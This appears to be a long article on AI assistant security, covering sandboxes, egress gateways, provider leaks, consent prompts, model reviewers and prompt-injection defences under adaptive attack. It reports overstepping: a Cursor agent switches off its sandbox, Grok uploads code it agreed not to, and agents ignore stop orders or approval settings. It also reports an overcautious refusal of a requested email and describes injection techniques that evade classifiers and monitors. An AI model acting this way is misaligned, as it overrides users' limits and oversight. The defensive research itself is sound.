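Isolation fails when the assistant can change the boundary. In ReLeak, for example, the code removed the sandbox's network settings. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* reports a similar case from Forever Security. In Cursor, a coding tool, a hostile web page supplied a command, and the user approved it with one keypress. When the sandbox blocked the command, the agent switched the sandbox off and tried again, although the page had not told it to. Cursor patched the flaw on 1 October 2026.

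The same research found gaps in the browsers built into coding tools. Claude Desktop and Microsoft's VS Code limited a local page to its own project folder, but the limit did not cover background scripts that the page could start. Such a script could read any file on the computer, and in the researchers' test the attack sent the files out. Codex had no folder limit. Neither Codex nor VS Code had a fix by 29 October 2026. Lockdown Mode does not apply to Codex, so users cannot rely on it there.

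Some activity also happens outside the boundary by design. Cowork first ran the whole agent inside its virtual machine, where no component could grant an exception. A failure at start-up then made the product unusable, so Anthropic moved the part that plans and calls tools outside and kept only code execution within. It also moved out Model Context Protocol servers that run on the user's computer. Anthropic says the first change had little effect on security, because the virtual machine still controls the files and network that code can reach. However, the Cloud Security Alliance notes that Cowork's web search and web fetch tools bypass its network controls entirely, which Anthropic documents but users can easily miss. An administrator who sets a short list of domains for the virtual machine has to restrict those two tools separately.

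Anthropic reports that the established components in these designs, such as the virtual machine software, proved dependable, but its own list-checking proxy failed. It advises other designers to be wary of custom components.

### A gateway that reads what is sent

A gateway is a program that every outbound request must pass through, and it checks each request before forwarding or blocking it. The assistant keeps its network access and loses only the requests that the gateway recognises as wrong. This control is therefore the most permissive, and it depends most on the gateway recognising those requests.

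The proxy that Anthropic added to Cowork accepts only one token, so it would reject even a second key that belonged to the user. It also blocks headers (extra fields in a request) that could make Anthropic's servers fetch an outside address.

Broader gateways scan the content, for example for text formatted like an access key. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* recommends removing such keys before a request leaves, but warns that this misses sensitive data that does not look like a key. A bank transaction, for example, looks like ordinary text. An attacker can also have the model disguise the data, as in the phishing prompt that told Claude to encode the credentials. A filter that looks for eight consecutive digits will miss an account number written out in words. For a task as predictable as the supplier reply, it is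 safer to accept only a known form, such as a prewritten message with a date in it, than to search free text for secrets.

The inspection also has to happen before the data leaves. Anthropic warns that once hidden text has caused an agent to send data out, the log records only a successful, authorised request.

Attackers can also target the gateway itself. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes attacks on decoy servers running LiteLLM, a gateway for requests to models and tools. When LiteLLM failed to validate a token, it treated the sender as a user with no restrictions. Even a one-character token worked, and attackers exploited the flaw. A gateway needs to refuse the request whenever its own code hits an error, as Mellafe Zuvic's ScopeGate does.

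### The model provider as a destination

All of these controls leave the connection to the model open. Unless the designer runs the model on their own machines, the company that runs it receives every email and statement the assistant reads, even without a prompt injection, so that company belongs in the sink table.

The software sometimes sends more data than the task requires. According to Hackaday, a group called Cereblab found that xAI's Grok coding agent uploaded the user's entire codebase and its full change history to xAI's servers. When a user told the agent never to upload a file, it agreed but uploaded the code anyway.

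Providers' terms differ on what data they keep. Business Today's *Zero retention vs data logs* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI offered businesses an arrangement under which it stores neither prompts nor answers. Anthropic was planning to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days to detect attacks spread over several requests.

Never storing data protects it better than promising to delete it. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) explains that a court had ordered the company to keep consumer conversations and API content indefinitely, including material it would normally have deleted within 30 days. The obligation ended on 26 September 2025. Customers with a zero-retention agreement were unaffected, because OpenAI had nothing of theirs to preserve.

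The strongest evidence about what happens at providers comes from Dragos, a security company. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* describes the test, which HD Moore led from July to November 2026. His team sent nearly two million prompts containing web addresses and credentials that no legitimate system would ever use. The prompts went through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies hosting AI models, according to ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves*. UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, which summarises a report by Ars Technica, says Moore put each secret in only one request to one provider, so if anyone used a secret, he knew which route had leaked it.

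The test found three kinds of problem:

1. **Break-ins.** At least three hosting providers showed signs of compromise. Attackers took hundreds of planted keys for Amazon's cloud service, tried some within hours, and used them for tens of thousands of requests. Real customers' prompts passed through the same systems, and the attackers almost certainly copied those too.
2. **Resellers reading prompts.** Several companies that resold access to models could see and keep customers' prompts with ordinary logging features, without breaking into anything.
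3. **Ignored privacy settings.** Systems at a Chinese AI laboratory opened the planted addresses from more than half of the requests sent to its models between July and October. For requests marked as "no data collection" or zero retention, the share was about two-thirds. Some of these requests had gone to American hosts that resold the laboratory's models.

An opened address shows that someone's system processed the prompt again, but not why. Misuse of the planted keys is harder to explain innocently. The test detects only those who act on what they read, so it would miss a provider that copied prompts without acting on them. The prompts went through a router with many hosts, so the results also do not measure how often data leaks from a large provider that a customer contacts directly.

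OpenRouter said that nobody had breached its own systems. It removed three providers and withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints (the addresses at which providers offer particular models), some of them as a precaution. It also adopted planted secrets as a regular test. Reports disagree on who the three were. ENTER.CO and IT之家's *因提示词和密钥外泄，全球最大 AI API 聚合平台 OpenRouter 清退 3 家服务商* both name Together AI, Phala and Novita, while Network Security Magazine wrote that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos had identified them. All three companies did publish disclosures, and ENTER.CO summarises them:

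- Together AI said that an AI coding agent had exposed a credential, with which an outsider downloaded stored samples of prompts.
- Phala reported that an attacker had compromised a server that handled requests from OpenRouter.
- Novita said that a routing error had sent some requests to MiniMax, the company that developed the model in question, between 28 May and 11 November.

Dragos benefits when its customers worry about leaks, but these admissions support its main finding, as does an earlier study of model routers. Risky Bulletin's *Malicious LLM proxy routers found in the wild* reports 28 malicious routers, of which 17 used planted cloud credentials and nine inserted harmful commands into the answers they returned. A malicious router can therefore inject instructions into an assistant that runs code, as well as receive the data it sends.

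Cybernews reports that Moore advises either hosting the model oneself, which is expensive, or dealing directly with a large provider. Customers who use a router can send their own planted secrets through it to check whether its privacy settings change where requests go.

A designer can also reduce the data sent to the provider. The search tool that returns only one supplier's messages from the last 90 days does this. If ordinary code looks up the payment on the bank statement and writes the date into a prepared reply, the statement never enters the model's input, so the provider receives the supplier's email and the user's question but no bank data.

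## Asking the user before data leaves

Some outbound flows depend on facts that only the user knows. The supplier's email may give a new address for its accounts department, or the payee on the bank statement may not match the supplier's name. The assistant then needs egress consent, which is the user's explicit approval of a particular outbound flow before it happens. This differs from consent in data protection law, which is a ground on which an organisation may process a person's data. European rules require that consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. A user who approves an email authorises that one message, and doesn't give legal consent for anyone whose details it contains.

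Software outside the model has to hold the tool call until the user answers, because an agent can ignore an instruction to ask first. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent started deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

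### What the request shows

Suppose the user has asked the assistant to email the payment date to the supplier, and hidden text has again led the model to add the last ten transactions. A poor request would look like this:

> **Send an email?** The assistant wants to reply to your supplier to confirm the invoice payment. *Allow / Always allow / Deny*

A careful user could approve this request because the description matches what they asked for. But the model wrote the description after reading the hidden text. The request leaves out the supplier's address and the message body, and choosing "Always allow" would also approve every later email.

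A good request would contain the following:

| Part | What the user sees |
|---|---|
| To | The supplier's full address, marked "you chose this address for this task" |
| Data | "3 March, rent, £1,150; 5 March, pharmacy, £14.20; 7 March, solicitor, £600" and seven more lines, each marked "from your bank statement" |
| Your request | "Check the invoice against my statement and tell them when I paid" |
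| Read before writing | The supplier's email of 12 March, marked "written by someone else" |
| Choices | Don't send; send only the payment date; send all of this once |

The software can fill in every row without asking the model for a description. It takes the recipient and the data from the arguments of the proposed call, and the user's words from its own stored copy. The marks come from the labels that information flow control attaches to data. If the model gives a reason, the interface can show it separately as the assistant's claim.

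The software must then send exactly what it displayed, once, and ask again if the model changes anything. It should refuse a message that contains encoded text, since the user can't read it. The request also needs its own part of the screen, where the model can't write or draw an imitation. Even so, the model could use the chat to prepare the user to approve the request, for instance by saying that suppliers need recent transactions to reconcile their records.

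People look at only parts of a permission request. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 32% said they check which file a request names and 25% said they focus on the command or title. Designers should therefore put the recipient and the most sensitive data first in the request. Salerno and colleagues recommend showing whether an action can be undone and letting users reject one action without ruling out the whole approach.

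### When to ask

*Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, can help a designer decide which data flows an assistant should ask the user about. Nissenbaum argues that people expect information to move in ways that suit the setting in which they shared it. A patient expects a doctor to send test results to a specialist, but not to the patient's employer. Later versions of the theory describe a flow by its subject, sender, recipient, type of information and the condition under which it moves, such as a promise of confidentiality. A flow violates contextual integrity when it breaks the norms of its setting, even if the information was never secret.

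For the invoice assistant, the test might give these answers:

| Flow | Does it fit the setting? | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Payment date to the supplier, at the user's request | Yes, customers often tell suppliers when they paid | Sends it |
| Ten unrelated transactions to the supplier | No, the supplier has no part in the user's other spending | Refuses |
| Bank statement to the user's accountant | Usually, if this person is still the accountant | Asks |
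| Payment date to a new address from the supplier's email | Unclear, since the sender may be a fraudster | Asks, and shows where the address came from |

The second row is the message in the sample request. A designer who can foresee such a flow should block it rather than ask the user, who might approve the attack. The detailed request is for flows that no rule covers.

Most of these norms are unwritten. If a model judges whether a data flow fits them, an attacker can use hidden text to invent a norm that permits the flow, such as an auditor's requirement to see all recent payments. An operator can avoid this by writing rules for common pairs of data and recipient before the assistant reads any mail.

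People also disagree about what data an assistant should share. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), participants mostly agreed about sharing their music history or hobbies with an assistant's tools, but split almost evenly over account credentials and employment details. No single default will suit most users for those two kinds of data, so asking the user is more useful there.

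Whether to share data sometimes depends on facts about the user's own life. *Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who writes to ask for the details of a family reunion. The user may be the only one who can tell whether the sender is a relative or a stranger.

### A home address given to a buyer

An information flow can break the norms of its setting without any attacker. Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026) summarises a Guardian report from September 2026 that Meta's new agent, Muse, had given a user's home address to a stranger. Matt Robb, a technology reviewer, had let Muse handle his listing for a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. A buyer named Usman agreed a price and received Robb's address. When he arrived hours later and wrote that he was there, he got the reply "yep I'm here!" Robb was not there and knew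 nothing about the sale, and Usman left after 20 minutes.

Robb had entered his address as the pickup location, but he said he had never allowed Muse to share it with buyers. A pickup address is meant for buyers, so the recipient and the type of information were both appropriate, but the usual conditions for sharing it had not been met. Sellers normally give out an address after accepting an offer and arranging to be at home, and Robb had done neither. According to TechRadar's *You gotta never do that again*, he later told Muse not to agree to a pickup without checking with him.

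Information flow control might have allowed this leak, because a designer could reasonably have listed buyers among the address's permitted readers. A filter for injected instructions would have found nothing in Usman's ordinary messages. But from a request such as "Give your home address to Usman for a pickup tonight?", Robb would have learned about the sale and that the address was about to be shared.

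The Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026) reports that Meta contacted Robb to discuss what had gone wrong. One case does not show how often this happens, and Robb had set Muse up as an experiment. The buyer's account, which the Guardian obtained separately, agrees with his on the main facts.

### How people answer

Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online and observed 25 in a laboratory for *Android Permissions* (2012). In both groups, 17% paid attention to an app's permissions while installing it, and only 3% of the survey respondents answered all three comprehension questions correctly. The permission screens listed technical categories before the app had done anything, so an AI assistant's request that shows the actual data may do better.

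Wu and colleagues asked 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary assistant by deciding which pieces of data it could share with various tools. Each person made 20 of these decisions, five of which included data that the task did not need. The researchers warned participants that the assistant might collect too much, and began with questions about privacy to make them more careful.

Participants still shared too much and withheld too much. Only 3% never shared anything unnecessary, and only 9% never withheld something the task required. Nobody made the right choice every time, according to the researchers' list of what each tool needed. People were more cautious with obviously sensitive data. They withheld a social security number in 46% of cases, although the task often required it, and overshared the name of an online workspace in 89%.

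Participants had also said which data they thought each task needed. They shared about 78% of the items they wrongly thought were necessary, and about 38% of those they correctly thought were unnecessary. Wu and colleagues interpret the 78% figure as a sign that many users believe an assistant even when it is wrong. This is a reason to show users their own request rather than the assistant's account of what it needs.

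Yan studied 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group had to approve or reject every action, and its members approved those seven 40% of the time. In this group, 88% allowed a call to the airport to confirm a flight, and 35% let the assistant read private messages. Some approvals may have been sensible, since people can welcome help they did not request. Fatigue is an unlikely explanation, because each person spent an average of only 142 seconds on all their decisions combined.

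Approval fatigue is the tendency of people who see many permission requests to approve them without reading. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers suspect the true share is higher because people were reporting on themselves. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

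Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026. Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%. These rates don't by themselves prove that users are careless, because if 97 of every 100 requests were harmless, someone who judged every request correctly would also approve 97. Anthropic accepts that most requests probably concern safe, routine commands.

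A test with dangerous commands is better evidence. The website Hyrax reports that testers in Anthropic's study blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic compared the testers with an automatic reviewer that it sells, so it benefits if people do poorly. The test also used coding commands, and people may read an email about their own bank account more closely.

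People may also approve because refusing would stop their work. Some coding tools ask whether the user trusts a project folder before working in it. Gal Weizman of Forever Security told Help Net Security in October 2026 that refusing makes the tool unusable, so "everyone just hits 'Trust'". Anthropic and Microsoft had both declined his company's reports of security flaws, citing this request as the user's protection. Weizman gives no figures for how many people click "Trust", and he has an interest in showing that the vendors were wrong. But a request gives little protection if the user can't practically refuse it, so the sample request for the invoice case includes an option to send only the payment date.

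### Requests a day and the chance of catching a bad one

The figures from the Claude Code test allow a rough calculation. Assume that a user catches a bad request 17% of the time during the first 50 requests of the day and 5% of the time after that. Assume also that one bad request arrives at a random point among N requests. For N above 50, the chance of catching it is

(50 × 0.17 + (N − 50) × 0.05) ÷ N

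Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each decision when they had to approve everything, which gives the last column:

| Requests a day | Chance of catching one bad request | Time spent answering |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17% | 1 minute |
| 50 | 17% | 7 minutes |
| 100 | 11% | 13 minutes |
| 200 | 8% | 27 minutes |
| 400 | 6.5% | 53 minutes |

Cutting 400 requests to 10 saves most of an hour and makes the user about 2.6 times as likely to catch the bad one, but they would still miss it five times out of six. The sudden fall in care after 50 requests is a simplification, and people would probably become less careful gradually.

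The 17% may also be too low for everyday tasks. In Yan's study, participants who were asked to approve every action blocked about 60% of the unrequested ones. The approval requests described each action in plain language, with the data, recipient or amount involved. The two studies used different people and different dangers, so the difference between 17% and 60% does not measure the effect of clear wording. Even if users blocked 60% of unrequested actions, an attacker whose hidden text triggered one would succeed about two times in five.

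### Asking less often

A system can ask the user less often by automatically allowing the data flows it can prove safe, as PRUDENTIA does with its labels. It can also ask once about a whole task. In *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026), the user can type a sentence granting access to their calendar for July. The system turns it into a formal permission, which the user can edit before it takes effect. If the assistant later needs more access, the interface shows only the permissions still missing. Permissions can overlap, though, so deleting one does not remove access that another still covers.

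Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, but 3% of the individual requests. This suggests that people read plans more closely, although they may reject many because the work looks poor rather than dangerous. A plan can only list what the assistant intends to do. In the invoice case, the user could approve "email the payment date to the supplier" before the assistant had read anything, but software would still have to check that the message contained only a date.

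Users can also set standing rules. Yan had 35 participants choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. The rules reduced the average number of approval requests from 18 to 10.9. But these participants blocked about 40% of the actions they hadn't asked for, compared with 60% in the group that had to review every action.

Participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", so most had decided little in advance. They approved by hand 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that ran. A rule of "never" for private data would not have blocked any action the day's tasks needed, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. Yan concludes that "ask" is not a neutral compromise between the other two options.

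The study does not show why people with rules approved more when asked. Yan also added participants to that group after random assignment ended, though the original sample gave a similar result. The finding is a reason for designers to set flows that a task cannot need to "never" themselves, rather than expecting users to do it.

### Permission from the user's own action

In *User-Driven Access Control* (2012), Franziska Roesner, Tadayoshi Kohno and colleagues propose building permission into actions the user already takes. For example, a photo app can include a camera button, but the operating system draws the button and detects the press. Pressing it gives the app access to the camera for that purpose, so the user never sees a separate permission prompt.

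The invoice assistant already uses this idea when the user picks the supplier's address from a list displayed by trusted software. The list has no "Allow" button to press out of habit, so the choice shows which recipient the user intends, which a click on "Allow" may not.

This works only for choices the user makes, and people use assistants partly to avoid making them. It doesn't help with tasks that run overnight. Choosing a recipient also doesn't show whether the user approves of the message's content.

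The assistant could instead prepare a draft and let the user press "Send" in their mail program. Pressing "Send" is a natural action, but the user still has to read the draft. The program should show the draft as plain text, so that opening it loads no outside images.

### Predicting the answer

Software could also learn to answer for the user. Wu and colleagues built a predictor that gives a language model the user's past decisions and basic facts about the user, such as age group and attitude to privacy. It also uses suggestions from a system that finds users with similar habits.

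The predictor matched the user's answer 85.1% of the time. Without any past decisions, its accuracy was 66.9%, and a history of one to four earlier questions raised it by 10.8 percentage points. Users had allowed 5,244 of the 7,563 requests in the data, so always answering "allow" would have been right 69.3% of the time. But it would have missed every refusal, whereas the predictor without a history caught about 69% of them.

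Wrongly allowing a flow is the more serious error here. With the full history, the predictor still allowed 15.2% of the requests that users had refused. When it answered only if it was confident, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it answered only 26% of requests and left the rest to the user.

It was least accurate on some of the data that matters most, at 59% for payment details and 71% for driving licence numbers. Most of these errors were refusals of requests the user would have allowed, which protects the data but blocks the task. The test included only answers of "always" and "never", so it left out every case in which people wanted the assistant to ask again.

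Even a perfect predictor of the user's choices would copy the user's mistakes, and participants in Wu and colleagues' study often shared data unnecessarily. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. A designer could use predictions to decide low-risk flows, such as sending film preferences to a cinema's booking service, and keep asking the user about bank data and new recipients.

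### Letting a model review the requests

A second model can review each action instead of the user. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic built such a reviewer because frequent permission requests cause approval fatigue, a sandbox needs new settings for each new capability, and switching off all requests is unsafe in most situations.

According to Hyrax, the reviewer blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), more than six times as many as the human testers. Its success rate did not fall as a session went on. Anthropic made the reviewer the default for individual and team plans in August 2026, but Hyrax reports that it remained optional for Claude Enterprise and the API.

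The reviewer missed 116 commands in that test, and the test does not show how well it would handle text written to deceive it. When Anthropic introduced the feature as a preview in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, it warned that the feature might allow a risky action when the user's intent was unclear or the feature lacked context, and that it might also block harmless actions. Anthropic recommended using it in isolated environments.

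In Yan's study, a model reviewed the 18 actions in advance, allowed eight and referred ten to the user, including all seven unrequested ones. When asked, participants approved the unrequested actions 46% of the time. Refusing such actions outright would have protected them better, but it would also have blocked the ones they wanted.

Users may not know that a model is deciding for them. Michael and Roesner found that the five commercial agents they tested tended to either ask users often or rely on a model that users could barely control. None of the 21 proposals they reviewed fully combined low user effort, formally defined rules and predictable enforcement.

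Michael and Roesner's clearest example of a hidden reviewer is Claude's chat product, which offers "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked" for each tool. With "Needs approval" selected, Claude created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log marked the call as needing no approval. They reproduced this at least three times in June and July 2026 and reported it to Anthropic. Claude told them it had inferred permission from their request, though a model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence. A draft stays in the user's mailbox, so no data had left, but a user who chose "Needs approval" would expect to be asked. The only way to prevent this was to block the tool.

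Codex handled this more openly. Its automatic review is a labelled setting that is off by default, but once on, it applies to every tool in the session. ChatGPT's automatic checks made its permissions stricter. It refused to send an email that the researchers had requested themselves but worded like a prompt injection.

Withdrawing permission can also be difficult. When a user reopened an old session in Claude Cowork, the session still had access to a folder, and Michael and Roesner found no way to revoke that access within the app. Only six of the 21 proposals clearly let users change or withdraw permissions later.

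Brigham and colleagues built Janus to compare ways of sharing decisions between users and software, and tested six designs in three scenarios. User input could greatly improve privacy and security, and help from a model could reduce users' effort, but no design was best in every scenario. The users were simulated, so the results show how each design performs under assumed behaviour, such as fatigue, not how real people would respond.

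For the invoice assistant, a reviewer could refuse to send the ten transactions and ask the user about the supplier's new address. The reviewer should not approve the address on its own, because its only evidence would be the email that asked for the change. The user can check the change by phoning the supplier on a number they already have.

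## Combining authorisation with prompt-injection defences and testing the result

The controls described so far work outside the model and are designed for cases where hidden text steers it. Other defences act on the model, or on the text it reads, so that hidden instructions succeed less often. An assistant can use both kinds, but its designer then needs to know how much each contributes, because a low attack success rate can come from a resistant model, a good policy or a weak attack.

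### Marking, training and classifiers

The simplest defences change only the model's input. Spotlighting marks untrusted passages, such as the text of an email, so that the model can tell them from the user's request. Prompt sandwiching repeats the request after the untrusted text, so that the model reads the request last.

Model developers can also train a model to ignore embedded instructions by showing it many attacks and rewarding answers that stay with the user's task. How well this works depends on how varied the attacks are. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) describes a study in which researchers added machine-written attacks to a model's training, but the attacks clustered on two templates. The success rate of an unfamiliar kind of attack then rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. Anthropic had a similar problem when it trained a model to recognise injections in tool results. Early versions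 became more likely to follow instructions planted in text that the user pasted.

A classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that scans each email or web page and flags or removes anything that looks like an injection. Adding one doesn't require changing the assistant's own model. But it may also remove ordinary text that the task requires, and an attacker can write instructions that look like ordinary text.

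### AgentDojo and its fixed attack

Researchers test most of these defences on AgentDojo, and many of the results for CaMeL, FIDES and Progent come from it. It simulates a bank, a Slack workspace, a travel service and an office, each with tools that the assistant can use. Every test pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. In one, the user asks the assistant to summarise an article that a colleague posted and send the summary to Alice. The article's web page contains an instruction to send Alice a phishing link. The version that Damianakis and Psounis used has 949 such pairs.

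A program then inspects the simulated accounts to see whether the assistant did what the attacker wanted. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) gives this check as a reason for choosing AgentDojo, because it distinguishes successful attacks from tool calls the model only claimed to have made.

The weakness is the benchmark's supplied attack text, which always uses the same wording to present the attacker's goal as an important note that the assistant must act on before continuing. A defence can score well by recognising that wording, but an adaptive attack changes its text in response to the defence.

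### Published defences under adaptive attack

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences this way, some against prompt injection and some against jailbreaks. They attacked each defence with a method likely to break it, such as a language model that keeps rewriting the attack, a model trained by trial and error, or human volunteers. More than 90% of attacks succeeded against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero.

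| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks parts of the input | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Above 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to resist injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classifiers | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the task again with only a request to summarise the tool results, and flags any tool call that recurs | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the design |

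Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the two input-marking methods, and 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign. The texts that passed the classifiers often looked harmless. One claimed that company policy required staff to record each rescheduled meeting by deleting a file. The attack on MELON told the model to ignore the instruction if it was only summarising, so the second run showed no sign of the attack.

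Unlike a stranger with an email account, these attackers had large computing budgets, and those attacking the classifiers could see the classifier's confidence score after each attempt. The tests also used different benchmarks, so the rates cannot be used to rank the defences. Nasr and colleagues still recommend classifiers as one part of a defence, because they are easy to add and stop unsophisticated attacks.

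Human attackers did better than software. In a competition, more than 500 people together succeeded in every scenario, while automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected subset.

None of the 12 defences restricts what the assistant may do the way a permission check or an information flow rule does. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether authorisation withstands an adaptive attacker.

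### AutoDojo: testing permission checks as well

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) included such controls among the ten defences they tested in *AutoDojo*. Their attacker is closer to a real outsider, because it cannot see the user's request or which defence is running and is told only whether each attack worked. In each of six rounds, a language model reviews which texts have succeeded so far, proposes reasons why the others failed and writes a new one.

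With GPT-4o-mini as the assistant's model, adapting the text roughly doubled the success rate against most of the defences that had done well, and took PIGuard from nothing to more than a quarter:

| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard (classifier) | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter (model that removes instructions) | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Protect AI (classifier) | 7.2% | 15.4% |
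| DRIFT (plan derived from the user's request, with a model as judge) | 2.6% | 6.4% |

Without a defence, adaptive attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time. Progent, which checks tool calls against a policy written from the user's request, reduced their success rate to 7.7%, and adapting the attack text gave no clear gain. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall.

However, the defences also reduced the number of tasks the assistants completed. CaMeL caused the largest drop on four of the five models. PIGuard and Protect AI cut completed tasks by between a quarter and a half, because they removed text the assistant needed. With DRIFT, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 45.6% of tasks, down from 70.2%. Progent and ROPE, a defence that tracks where values came from, each lowered the completion rate by at most 7 percentage points. Some of the researchers who ran this comparison also designed ROPE, so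 others should repeat that result.

A defence can also look more effective than it is if the model already resists the attack. On Claude Haiku 4.5 the fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time with no defence, so any defence tested on that model with that attack would have looked excellent.

### Why vague requests are harder to protect

Ma and colleagues also sorted the users' tasks by how much of each task was specified in outside text. Some requests state the action and every detail, such as a new postal address. Some name the action but leave a detail to a document, as in "pay the bill in this file". Others leave the action itself open, as in a request to do everything on a to-do list.

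On GPT-4o-mini with PIGuard, adaptive attacks succeeded 17.3% of the time on the fully stated requests and 54.2% on the open ones. When the user has asked the assistant to follow a document, the attacker can add an item to the list in it and no longer needs text that looks like an instruction to the model. With Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, the attack success rate was at most 11% in every category. For Progent and DRIFT, this was partly because they often allow only reading tools when a request doesn't name an action, which also stops the assistant from doing the work.

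Fei and colleagues prove a general limit that helps explain the classifiers' trouble. Suppose a system sees only text, with no separate record of who wrote it. Let p(genuine) be the chance that it accepts a value, such as an account number, from a genuine document, and p(forged) the chance that it accepts one from a forgery. Then

p(genuine) − p(forged) ≤ D

where D measures how far the two kinds of document differ as text, from 0 (indistinguishable) to 1 (always distinguishable). If D is 0.1 and the system accepts 95% of genuine invoices, it must accept at least 85% of the forged ones. If the attacker copies the format perfectly, D is 0 and the system accepts both equally often.

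A classifier can look for instructions addressed to the model because ordinary invoices don't contain them. A false account number in the usual place looks like a real one, so to reject it the software needs information from outside the text, such as an authenticated sender or an account number that the user supplied.

### How recent models perform

Gray Swan, a security company, runs a public competition called the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena with AI companies and the AI institutes of the UK and US governments. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a round in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models from late 2025. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the assistant took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. The success rate ranged from 0.5%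 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Newer models do better on a benchmark drawn from the arena. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts. That chance was 2.0% for Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8, compared with 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

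There are reasons to be cautious about these figures. According to Damianakis and Psounis, Anthropic replays a fixed set of attacks from the competition, so the figures probably do not measure what happens when an attacker adapts to Opus 5. Gray Swan also gives each sponsoring company the attacks on its own models, which may help the company train against similar attacks.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's own attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, instructions hidden in material an agent reads succeeded in 3.77% of attempts on average. Attacks in the user's own message succeeded about 0.05% of the time. TechRepublic notes that neither number is the probability of a breach in a working product.

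Damianakis and Psounis provide independent evidence on a newer model, Claude Haiku 5.5, which they attacked with their own tool, AutoPI. It works through a catalogue of 132 ways to phrase an injection and rewrites those that fail. AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded in 4 of 97 scenarios, and AutoPI succeeded in 6, with up to 529 attempts per scenario. Against an open model, Qwen3.6-35B, the fixed attack succeeded in 10.4% of scenarios and adaptive attackers in up to 84.1%. AutoPI used Qwen to write its attacks, and a stronger attacking model might have succeeded in more scenarios against Haiku. Damianakis and Psounis did not test Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 because hundreds of attempts per scenario would have exceeded their budget.

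| Model | Test | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's benchmark | At least one success in 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan's benchmark | At least one success in 15 attempts | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own attacks | Average share of attempts that succeed | 3.77% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | AutoPI on AgentDojo | Scenarios broken within 529 attempts | 6.2% |
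| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google's tests, cited by Damianakis and Psounis | Scenarios broken within 150 attempts | 40% |

The Gemini figure rose to 64% when the attacker used only text that imitates a new turn in the conversation, so the attacker that was free to choose any technique had not found the best one.

Results also depend on where the assistant works. VentureBeat reports that attackers got through to Claude Opus 4.8 on 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment, and on 2.09% after Anthropic added safeguards around the model. In a browser, attackers hijacked it about 31% of the time before those safeguards engaged. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a browser rate of zero for Opus 5 across 129 scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, that result would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%.

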